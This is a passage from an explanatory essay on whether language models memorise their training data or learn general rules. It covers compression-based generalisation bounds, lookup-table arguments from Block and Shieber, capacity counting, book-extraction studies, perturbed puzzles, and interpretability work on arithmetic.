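3. The chance that at least one hypothesis exceeds its margin is at most the sum of these chances. Since the weights add up to at most 1, the sum is at most δ.

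Otherwise every hypothesis stays within its margin, including whichever one training picks. Like uniform convergence, the argument covers all the hypotheses at once, but the margin is narrower for hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

For 50,000 yes-or-no labels and a probability of 95%, the margins are:

| Length of the description | Compared with the list of labels | Added to the training error |
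|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 2% | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 20% | 0.26 |
| 36,000 bits | 72% | 0.50 |
| 50,000 bits | 100% | 0.59 |

If a network fits every training label and has a 1,000-bit description, it gets at most about 8% of new cases wrong. If the description is as long as the list, the bound rises to 59%, which is worse than guessing. The description has to be well short of the list, under 36,000 bits, before the bound beats guessing. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% requires a description of about 1,400 bits, or 3% of the list's length.

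Storing exceptions also weakens the guarantee for a network. Suppose a random 10% of the labels are wrong and a network reproduces them all. Even given the rule, specifying those errors takes about 23,000 bits, so the network's description must be at least about that long, and the bound can't fall below 40%. If we can remove the exceptions and keep a 1,000-bit rule, the training error rises to 10% but the bound drops to 18%. The best guarantee may therefore apply to a simplified version of the network without the memorised exceptions.

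Wilson stresses that the bound applies to any network, however it was trained, and requires only the training loss and the size of the compressed file. The bound also separates real labels from random ones, which capacity can't do, because a network that stores random labels can't have a description much shorter than those labels. He cites a 2022 result showing that the error of a network with millions of parameters was at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

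### Guarantees for language models

Bounds for language models are harder to obtain, because the models are very large and the tokens in a text depend on one another. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first bounds that were better than guessing. The paper counted each document as one example, so that the examples were independent.

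They also had to limit the loss, since a token to which the model gives almost no probability can cost any number of bits. They mixed the model's predictions with an even guess over all *V* tokens in the vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/*V*.

No token then costs more than log₂(*V*/α) bits. With about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the limit is 19 bits.

For an ordinary GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the bound was still 70.76 bits per token, while giving every token equal probability scores 15.62. Lotfi and colleagues therefore trained new networks that compress well. Each one starts from random parameters that anyone can regenerate from a short seed, so describing them takes almost no space. Training can change a layer's grid of weights only by adding the product of two narrow grids, and a fixed random formula computes the numbers in the narrow grids from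 a much shorter list. The file holds only that list, rounded, and a few bits for the settings the researchers chose.

This brought the bound down to 12.12 bits per token but made the model much worse. It needed 10.53 bits per token to encode held-out text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary GPT-2, and its own text was often ungrammatical. The ordinary GPT-2 had no useful bound, although it must have learned more about English.

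In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used individual tokens as the examples instead. Their datasets, OpenWebText and Amber, contain 9 billion and 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound divides the length of the description by the number of examples, so with this many examples it could stay useful for far longer descriptions. Because tokens depend on one another, the researchers replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each step in a sequence to depend on the earlier ones.

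They could then take models that companies had already released and round the parameters. The table includes Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, rounded to two bits per parameter. Guessing takes 15.62 bits per token for GPT-2 and 14.97 for Llama 2.

| Model | Parameters | What the guarantee covers | Bits per token, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, trained in compressible form | 124 million | New documents | 12.12 |
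| GPT-2 design, trained in compressible form | 849 million | New documents | 12.01 |
| Released GPT-2, rounded | 124 million | New next tokens in old contexts | 7.61 |
| Released GPT-2, rounded | 774 million | New next tokens in old contexts | 10.47 |
| Released Llama 2, rounded | 7 billion | New next tokens in old contexts | 4.28 |
| Released Llama 2, rounded | 13 billion | New next tokens in old contexts | 4.51 |
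| Released Llama 2, rounded | 70 billion | New next tokens in old contexts | 6.39 |

The rounded Llama 2 models write good text, so these guarantees apply to models much closer to the ones people have used. But they cover less, because they only limit the average loss on new tokens that follow text already in the dataset. These tokens are drawn afresh, one at each point in the dataset, from the process that produced the text. The bound doesn't cover text with new beginnings, such as most user questions. The versions of Llama 2 adapted for conversation also had looser bounds.

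Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, so a model can't do well just by repeating the one it saw. For GPT-2 models of different sizes, they also estimated the quantity that the bound limits and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, because they compared only a few sizes and almost anything that improves with size would show a high correlation.

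Their comparison with a real lookup table is more convincing. A Markov chain records how often each token follows each run of *k* tokens. They calculated bounds for such tables and for compressed GPT-2 models that could see only the same number of preceding tokens:

| Preceding tokens available | GPT-2, bits per token at most | Markov chain, bits per token at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
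| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

With at most one preceding token, the table has a better guarantee than GPT-2. With more preceding tokens, the table must store so many combinations that its guarantee soon becomes worse than guessing, while GPT-2's keeps improving. GPT-2 must therefore contain something more compact than a list of word sequences.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested what a model loses as it is compressed. They trained GPT-2 models either on number sequences generated by short formulas or on random sequences of the same numbers, then rounded the parameters more and more coarsely. Accuracy fell much sooner on the random sequences. Heavy compression therefore seems to remove stored examples before it removes patterns, which is useful if the aim is to certify the patterns.

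### What larger models do to the bound

In the earlier of the two papers, Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models have better bounds and compress better, but the effect was small. The four larger networks had bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits per token, compared with 12.12 for the smallest, and the bounds did not improve steadily with size. Two of the four also had worse bounds than the smallest on the share of tokens that the model's top guess gets wrong. However, Lotfi and colleagues had tuned only the smallest network thoroughly, so better settings might have improved the others' results.

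For the released models, the trend is the opposite. At two bits per parameter, the largest Llama 2 takes about 140 billion bits and the smallest about 14 billion. Spread over 1.2 trillion tokens, these lengths give margins of about 0.20 × Δ and 0.064 × Δ. If Δ is 16 bits, that is 3.2 bits per token for the largest model and 1.0 for the smallest, and the largest model's lower training loss doesn't offset the difference. With simple rounding, then, the larger models took more memory to store. Wilson writes that networks with more parameters can take less after training, which may be true with some other methods of compression.

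These comparisons keep the dataset fixed. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) lets the dataset grow with the model, in the proportion that makes the best use of a given amount of computation, so the number of parameters per training token stays constant. The paper's upper bound on the gap between loss on training data and loss on new data also depends on how much the loss varies and on how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters have only a fixed number of bits. Both decrease as models grow, so the bound shrinks.

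Finzi and colleagues explain why larger models tolerate more rounding by showing that, as models grow, the rate at which they take in new information rises more slowly than their capacity. If that is right, a large model may have unused capacity even when its training text contains far more bits than it could hold, and capacity becomes a worse guide to what a model has learned as models get bigger.

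### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

Wilson argues that the bound removes much of the mystery about large networks. They can fit almost anything, but among the solutions that fit, they prefer those with short descriptions. He illustrates such a soft preference with a polynomial, a sum of powers of *x* up to *x*¹⁵ with adjustable coefficients. Training adds a penalty

γ⁰*w*₀² + γ¹*w*₁² + … + γ¹⁵*w*₁₅², with γ greater than 1,

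where *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of *x*ʲ. If γ is 2, a coefficient on *x*¹⁰ costs 1,024 times as much as a constant term of the same size. Given points on a straight line, the model draws a nearly straight line, but it can still bend when the data require it. On three kinds of data and a range of sample sizes, it did at least as well as both a polynomial that stopped at *x*² and one that went up to *x*¹⁵ without the penalty.

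Most neural networks are trained without such a penalty. Wilson calls it an open question why larger ones should tend towards compressible solutions. One clue he gives is that, as a network grows, solutions whose parameters can shift a little without raising the loss take up a larger share of the parameter space. That makes them easier to find, and they are also easier to compress because their parameters need fewer digits. He also points to experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data. These networks generalised about as well as ordinarily trained ones, so this tendency doesn't seem to depend on the training method.

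Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a solution simple doesn't explain why it generalises. Classical theory has theorems about simple classes of models, where "simple" means that the class has low capacity, though individual models in it can be arbitrarily complicated. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of a single solution, which depends on the language used to describe it, since a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. They see no theorem linking this kind of simplicity to generalisation, and conclude that explanations now rely on the word "simplicity" where they used to rely on a theorem.

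They reply that the compression bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are also compressible, which is an assumption about the learning problem. They also note that Wilson's theorem is essentially an older method, which sorts models into classes of increasing capacity and penalizes the larger classes more.

We can test the objection with labelings that aren't simple. Suppose that, before seeing any data, someone lists 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label every possible photograph, choosing each label by coin toss. Every entry is extremely complicated, but its position on the list takes only 1,000 bits to specify. If one entry fitted all 50,000 training labels, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most about 8%, the same as for a 1,000-bit program, because the theorem requires a short name fixed in advance, not a simple rule. In practice no entry would come close to fitting, because a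 random list has virtually no chance of containing the pattern. Short programs and compressible networks often do fit real data, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are therefore right that the bound leaves the main thing unexplained. But once someone has trained and compressed a network, they have measured its compressibility and no longer need to assume it. The guarantee then holds whether or not the world is simple, and whether or not the prior resembles the network's inductive bias. A badly chosen prior only makes the bound looser.

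The guarantee also requires the loss to have a limited range. The examples must be drawn independently from the same source as the new cases, unless Azuma's inequality applies in place of Hoeffding's. The description language must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise someone could invent a language in which one character stands for the whole list of training answers, and the list would seem to have a very short description.

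Researchers have not settled why compressible networks so often fit real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three options. The first is that the world itself is simple, which they find too sweeping. The second is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. The third is to look for a separate explanation in each field, since a preference for simplicity doesn't help everywhere. They cite work in which the standard ReLU units were nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data. But they call this field-by-field approach something of a retreat, and they endorse none of the three.

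### Structure that a limited observer can find

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, but a network has only a limited amount of computation for each answer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this limit into description length. Among all programs that run within a time *T*, they take the program *P* that minimises

length of *P* + expected number of bits needed for the data with the help of *P*.

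The length of this best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with that much time can extract. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures how much still looks random to that observer.

Finzi and colleagues' clearest example uses rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 possible rules. They trained language models to predict what a random starting row would look like after 48 steps.

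- Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. After 48 steps the whole pattern has simply moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and the data had little epiplexity and little entropy.
- Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks made no progress. Entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was close to zero.
- Rule 54 produces shapes that travel and collide. The networks kept improving as they got more computation, and the data had high epiplexity and a moderate amount of entropy.

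With unlimited time, all three cases would be equally easy, because anyone could apply the eight-bit rule 48 times. Data can therefore have a very short description that a network never finds.

A network also doesn't always learn the shortest rule first. On rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their descriptions grew longer as they improved, probably because they were learning how more of the shapes behave. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, with a much shorter description. They had probably learned the eight-bit rule itself. A longer description can therefore mean that a network has learned more regularities without finding the rule behind them.

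To estimate the length of a network's description, Finzi and colleagues use the fact that a receiver can repeat the training. The sender encodes the first example with the untrained network's predictions, and both sides then train on that example. They do the same with the next example, and end up with identical networks without ever sending the parameters. This total covers the network and the training data together, so they subtract the bits that the finished network would need for the same data:

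estimated description length = sum over examples of (loss just before training on the example − loss of the finished network on it).

If five successive examples take 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits during training and the finished network needs 3 bits for each, the estimate is 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 bits. The method counts each example's bits before the network trains on it, so storing an example reduces the bits needed during training only if it helps with later examples. Finzi and colleagues call this method a heuristic. A stricter method, in which one network learns from examples that another generates, typically gives estimates several times smaller but ranks datasets in much the same order.

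They also compared text, chess games and small photographs. Text had the most epiplexity and photographs the least, although photographs contained the most information overall. More than 99% of the information in photographs was random to the networks, such as exact pixel values. Even in text, structure was only a tiny fraction of the total. High epiplexity means the data contains a lot to learn, but what a network learns from it may still be useless for a particular task.

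### Short descriptions that fail elsewhere

Freeborn argues that compression is necessary but not sufficient for what he calls systematic understanding. A system understands a property in this sense if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model to what it represents, and the system can derive predictions from the model. A pure lookup table fails because it grows with the number of examples, but a network that compresses its training data can also fail if it compresses the data in the wrong way.

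Suppose nearly every photograph of a ship in a collection shows open water. A network could then recognise ships by looking for water, a rule that takes far fewer bits to describe than a list of labels. The countable-hypothesis bound would rightly guarantee good results on new photographs from the same collection, but the network would miss a ship in dry dock. Freeborn says a system that relies on such shortcuts "compresses noise rather than signal".

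That description goes too far, since the link between ships and water is a real pattern in the collection and holds for new photographs from it. The shortcut fails only on photographs from elsewhere. Freeborn's own test shows the problem better. It checks whether predictions stay the same when we change things that shouldn't matter, such as the background or the lighting, and he accepts that what shouldn't matter depends on what the predictions are for. By this test, a network that relies on water has not learned to recognise ships, however short its description.

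The problem hardly arises with the division table, because the table contains every possible case. If a short procedure gets every case right in the half the network wasn't trained on, there are no further cases it could fail on.

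## When is a model too small to be a lookup table?

A lookup table can answer every question correctly if someone has filled in every entry. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a table for conversation. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person in a typed conversation.

Programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. They record on tape the strings in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence from one of them. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it has "the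 intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all the replies.

The tape would have to hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings if, as Block assumes, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. A tree that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say would still have about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if the judge types half the sentences. Block also suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, but *GAZP vs. GLUT* calculates that even then a table of conversations with twenty ten-word remarks would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries.

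Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he aimed to refute a definition of intelligence. But a real network has to fit into a computer, so we can use its size to judge whether it could be a table of this kind.

### Tables too large for the universe

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but argues that a short test would expose any physical version of it. The programmers don't know in advance what a judge will ask, so they can't store only the few replies that the test will need. They have to store replies to a large share of all possible questions, and the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length.

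To find out how long the test must be, Shieber estimates how much information the universe could hold. He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, gets 10¹⁸⁴ bits and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. English text carries about one bit per character, so there are roughly 2⁶⁷⁰ plausible texts of 670 characters, more than 10²⁰⁰. A table therefore can't cover everything a judge might say in 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. With a stricter physical limit of 10¹²⁰ bits, which Shieber also discusses, about 400 characters are enough to rule out a table.

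A machine with a partial table might still do well by luck. If it can handle at most half of all possible conversations, the chance that it handles at least three-quarters of *n* randomly chosen ones is below e^(−*n*/16), or about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The judge has to choose the questions at random and keep them secret, since programmers who know the questions can prepare for them.

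Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, makes a similar argument about addition, where the rule is known exactly. Someone who can't add sits in a room with a book of instructions, and people outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, each with ten billion sections for the second, and so on through all twenty. The person finds the entry that matches the list and copies out the sum printed there. Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist. Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

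Book C combines the two methods. It uses a table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. The table has 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque estimated to be the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. The person adds the twenty numbers one at a time, using this table and keeping track of the carries. Levesque counts this as addition too, with ten-digit blocks in place of single digits. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, using the same table would be pure lookup. So a system can contain a huge table and still follow a rule, provided the task has far more possible inputs than the table has entries.

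Levesque concludes that nobody could produce the sums of twenty ten-digit numbers without really adding. The size of Book A rules out looking up every answer, but he also assumes, without proof, that the only alternative is a procedure that takes the numbers apart, combines the pieces and extends easily to lists of any length. A procedure that works only for some numbers would also fit into a small book.

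### Counting what a model can do

A table for adding two 20-digit numbers has 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ entries, if we allow numbers to start with zeros. Each answer takes about 67 bits. A network with eight billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 128 billion bits, so even if it stored nothing else, it would have room for fewer than two billion answers. The chance that a randomly chosen sum would be among them is about 2 in 10³¹.

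The general argument counts functions. If a model takes *B* bits to write down, there are at most 2ᴮ versions of it, and together they can realise at most 2ᴮ functions from questions to answers. Take *m* questions with *k* possible answers each, and choose the correct answers at random. Any one function matches all of them with probability 1/*k*ᵐ, so

chance that any version of the model matches all the answers ≤ 2ᴮ / *k*ᵐ.

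The bound falls below 1 when *m* × log₂(*k*) exceeds *B*, and halves with each bit of excess. This is the same counting argument used to explain why short descriptions are unlikely to fit by luck, except that *B* is now the full size of the model, so the model doesn't have to be compressed.

The full division table for the prime 113 has 12,656 entries with 113 possible answers each, so listing the answers takes about 86,300 bits. A model of 80,000 bits, such as a network with 5,000 16-bit parameters, has at most a 1 in 2⁶³⁰⁰ chance of being able to match a table of this size filled with random answers. If such a model gets the whole division table right, it is a shorter description of the answers than the list.

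The networks in the experiments were larger than this. The smallest transformer that Song and Ye trained on the division table had 17,500 parameters, or 280,000 bits even at 16 bits each. The smallest that Morris and colleagues measured had about 80,000 parameters and stored 339,000 bits of random data, nearly four times the size of the table. At Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter, a network would need about 110,000 parameters to hold the table. But 0.785 is a lower bound on capacity and *B* has to be an upper bound, so a smaller network may still be able to hold it.

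The counting argument is therefore of little use for ordinary networks on this table. Testing a network on the half of the table left out of training is more useful, because the network can't have stored those answers.

Even a network too small to store a list of answers may fail on new cases. A network that can't hold more than 20,000 bits can't list all 6,328 training answers, which make up half the full table and take about 43,200 bits. But a program could record which entries were in the training half, compute division for those, and answer 0 to every other question. The record takes one bit per entry in the full table, or 12,656 bits, and the line of Python for division takes 152, so the program would fit into 20,000 bits. It would answer every training question correctly but get nearly all the others wrong. Training is very unlikely to produce such a program, but the network's size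 doesn't rule it out.

### When the argument applies

The counting argument applies to a real model only if *B* includes everything the model can use, including its code and any attached database, and the questions are drawn at random from a space far too large for *B* bits to cover. A book with 10²⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ sums in Levesque's room would be useless, because it would almost never contain a randomly chosen sum. But if every test uses the same few thousand questions, a small table is enough to answer them.

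Levesque also rules out getting answers from elsewhere during the test, such as from a calculator or a friend on the phone. For a language model, that means no web search, no running programs and no answers in the prompt.

Finally, there must be no easy shortcut to the answers, because a shortcut can let a small table cover a huge number of possible questions. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to ask whether the sum of two 20-digit numbers is even, but a table with four entries answers them all, because the answer depends only on whether each number is odd or even. For the question of whether the sum has 21 digits, a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of first digits, gets about 95% of random cases right.

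If a model meets all these conditions, we can rule out a full table but not a partial table with tricks added. Block suggested combining a few stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. That program, about 200 lines long, looks for words such as "father" and replies with a stock question. Block thought such a hybrid might do as well as most people, who get bored and distracted during long tests.

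A partial table for addition could store sums for only the first three digits of each number, which takes a million entries, and estimate the rest. It would come within 1% of almost every 20-digit sum but would almost never be exactly right. It would do well on a test that accepted approximate answers.

A flawed procedure can be as short as the correct one. Suppose a model adds column by column but decides whether to carry by looking only at the two digits in the column to the right. It misses carries that pass through more than one column, so it gives 102 for 145 + 57 instead of 202. The model gets 95.5% of random two-digit sums right, but only about 40% of 20-digit sums and fewer than 1% of 100-digit sums.

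We can only find such flaws by testing the model. If it gets 1,000 random 20-digit sums right, we can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 0.3% of all 20-digit sums wrong, but we still don't know how it does on 30-digit sums.

Freeborn notes that critics of language models sometimes call them "blockheads", after Block's machine. Freeborn himself suggests that networks often rely on many fragments, each reliable in a limited area, with little to unify them. The counting argument can't rule this out, and researchers have found collections of narrow heuristics in language models that do arithmetic.

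### Language models and their training text

Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 model with eight billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At their measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens. Even if the text contained one bit of information per token, the model would have room for only 0.2% of it.

Some newer models have much more room to store examples. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion more in a built-in memory, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has 250 billion parameters and a training mixture of 10 trillion tokens. The model in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) is much smaller, with 12 billion parameters and about 10.6 trillion training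 tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Training tokens per bit of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Morris and colleagues | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 gigabytes | 520 |
| Mellum 2 | 12 billion | 10.6 trillion | 5.4 gigabytes | 245 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 10 trillion | 113 gigabytes | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 45 trillion | 337 gigabytes | 17 |

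These figures are rough because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in far smaller networks that use all their parameters for every token, while the three 2026 models use only some of theirs. But even if every parameter of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash held 16 bits, the model would have only about a quarter of a bit per training token. All four models are too small to be lookup tables of their training text, though the two largest fall short by much less than the 2024 example.

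Extra capacity seems to matter most for facts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller of two related models did much worse than the larger on tests of factual knowledge, and attributes this to its smaller number of parameters. The smaller model still beat the previous best open model at reasoning about code and mathematics. We would expect this if each new fact takes additional capacity while a procedure can cover new cases without growing, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence for that explanation.

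For some tasks, the training text is too short to contain most of the answers, so no model could have stored them from that text, whatever its capacity. Fifteen trillion tokens contain at most 15 trillion sums, so the chance that they include a random sum of two 20-digit numbers is less than 2 in 10²⁷. Capacity matters for smaller tasks, such as adding two six-digit numbers. There are 10¹² of those sums, and 15 trillion tokens could in principle include them all. But a table of the answers would take about 10 trillion bits, even if it listed each pair of numbers in only one order. That is about 80 times as much as eight billion 16-bit parameters can hold.

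### Why the average misleads

A model doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly among its training tokens. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or roughly 271,000 bits at Shieber's one bit per character. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, could hold 252 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter, enough for about 930,000 books of that length. So it can store some books completely, even though it has room for only a tiny part of its training text.

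Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books was stored in each of 14 models. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

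That threshold is stricter than it looks. A model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would reproduce all 50 tokens only 0.5% of the time. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books in its training data. But the passages extracted from the first Harry Potter book covered 96.3% of its text. When Cooper and colleagues counted only passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time, coverage was still 43%. The extracted passages covered less than 2% of most of the books, and less than 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*.

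Cooper and colleagues then had the model write out the whole Harry Potter book. They prompted it with "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line, and fed its own output back to it, adding only the chapter headings. The result was nearly identical to the original, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

A low extraction score doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorized a book. With 50-token prompts, the extracted passages covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but with 800-token prompts they covered nearly 80%.

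Models of similar size also differed greatly. The extracted passages covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist* for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Differences in training, such as how often a text appeared in the data, probably matter more here than the number of parameters. To find out whether a model has stored a particular book, we have to test it on that book.

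## What evidence besides capacity shows that a model has learned a rule?

We also need direct tests to find out whether a model has learned a rule. Researchers can change problems that the model has already solved, study the computation inside it, remove some of its weights, or trace its answers to training documents. None of these methods rules out every other explanation, so they work best together.

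### Changing a problem the model has solved

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "We are both knaves" and Ben says "Ann is a knave". A knight can't claim to be a knave, so Ann is lying, and Ben must be a knight. If Ann instead says "At least one of us is a knave", Ann is the knight and Ben is the knave. A model that has only stored the first answer will probably get the changed puzzle wrong.

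Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used this idea to measure memorisation. They gave two language models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, extra training on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people from two to eight. Then they changed one statement, or part of one, so that each puzzle had a different solution. Their score is

memorisation score = share of puzzles solved × share of those no longer solved after the change.

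The score reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight people. A model with an imperfect method would also fail some changed puzzles, so the useful comparison is with puzzles it never trained on. Scores on those new puzzles were generally lower, which suggests that the models had stored many of the training answers.

The same training also made the models better at new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer people than the training puzzles. GPT-4o mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, and then solved 52% of new ones. Guessing would solve one in 256. About 10²⁴ such puzzles exist, so the training set covered almost none of them.

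Llama's memorisation score rose during training, even though the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. This can happen because the score also depends on how many puzzles the model solves. If a model solves 40% of the training puzzles and fails three-quarters of those after the change, its score is 30%. If it later solves all of them and fails half after the change, its score is 50%, although it has become more consistent.

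Two other experiments in the study are harder to interpret. Llama improved even when every training answer had at least one role wrong, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the roles that remained correct. But they had reversed anywhere from one role to all of them, about three on average in a five-person puzzle, so each person's role was wrong more often than right. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to phrase an answer. GPT-4o mini did not improve when trained the same way.

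They also fitted a linear classifier to Llama's internal states for 400 statements, and it separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. However, they measured its accuracy on those same 400 statements. Each internal state consists of 4,096 numbers, and by Cover's formula a linear classifier with that many weights can fit any labels on 400 points in general position. The accuracy was much lower before the extra training, so the result is still some evidence that the models had learned to tell true statements from false ones.

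Failing a changed problem doesn't always mean that a model memorised the original. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars, the models got almost every puzzle wrong, probably because they associate the word "knight" with honesty. The kind of mistake can help identify memorisation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out that a model that relies on memory may keep giving the original answer after one number in the problem changes.

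*GeoLaux* (2025) reports a test in which an AI model changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems but kept the shapes and questions the same, and people checked the results. The performance of the models tested did not change significantly, and they almost never gave the old answers, so stored answers can't explain their success on these problems. The models may still have learned a separate method for each familiar type of figure, since the figures didn't change. New numbers can also make a problem easier or harder because, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes, they alter its mathematical constraints.

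### Studying the computation

Correct answers to changed problems are evidence that a model has learned a procedure, but they don't show what the procedure is. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the procedure that four language models use for arithmetic. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the values in one component with the values it had on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the output moved from 158 towards 38. Repeating this for every component showed which ones affected the answer.

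For each arithmetic operation, Llama 3 8B produced its answers mostly with about 200 units in each of 16 later layers, or 3,200 units in total. The researchers matched 91% of these units to a simple pattern. One unit, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

Together, many such hints can single out one answer. Suppose one unit makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results ending in 8, and a third for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

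The capacity of these units doesn't rule out a lookup table. There are 501,501 additions of whole numbers with a result of at most 1,000, and a list of the answers takes about 5 million bits. The 3,200 units have about 39 million parameters, which could hold the list 28 times over at 3.6 bits each. But most of the units respond to large groups of problems, which units storing a list of separate answers would not do.

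The heuristics are partial rules, and even together they still produce mistakes. When Llama got a problem wrong, the relevant heuristics were usually present but didn't raise the correct answer's score enough. Nikankin and colleagues warn that they may have missed some patterns because they looked for ones that people can recognise. They also tested only numbers that the models read as single tokens, and models that read one digit at a time may work differently.

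Later research has found more general procedures. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for different digit positions and confirms their role by intervening on them. It also describes Kantamneni and Tegmark's 2025 proposal that language models add by rotation, much like the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The explanations may overlap, since a unit that responds to every fifth result could be one part of a rotating wave. But *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

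### Removing weights tied to memorisation

If a model uses different weights for stored examples and for general procedures, removing the weights for stored examples should leave the procedures working. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for these weights by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

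A direction that many examples use has noticeable curvature for all of them, while a direction that stores one example may have high curvature for that example alone. Suppose a shared direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, and another direction has a curvature of 100 for one example and 0 for the rest. The average curvature is then 1 for the shared direction and 0.1 for the other. Merullo and colleagues therefore removed the directions with low average curvature, without needing to know which examples the model had stored.

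In an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, they edited three of the later layers. Before the edit, the model recited 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word, and afterwards it recited 3.4%. It needed only about 0.26 bits more per token to encode ordinary text. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
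| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
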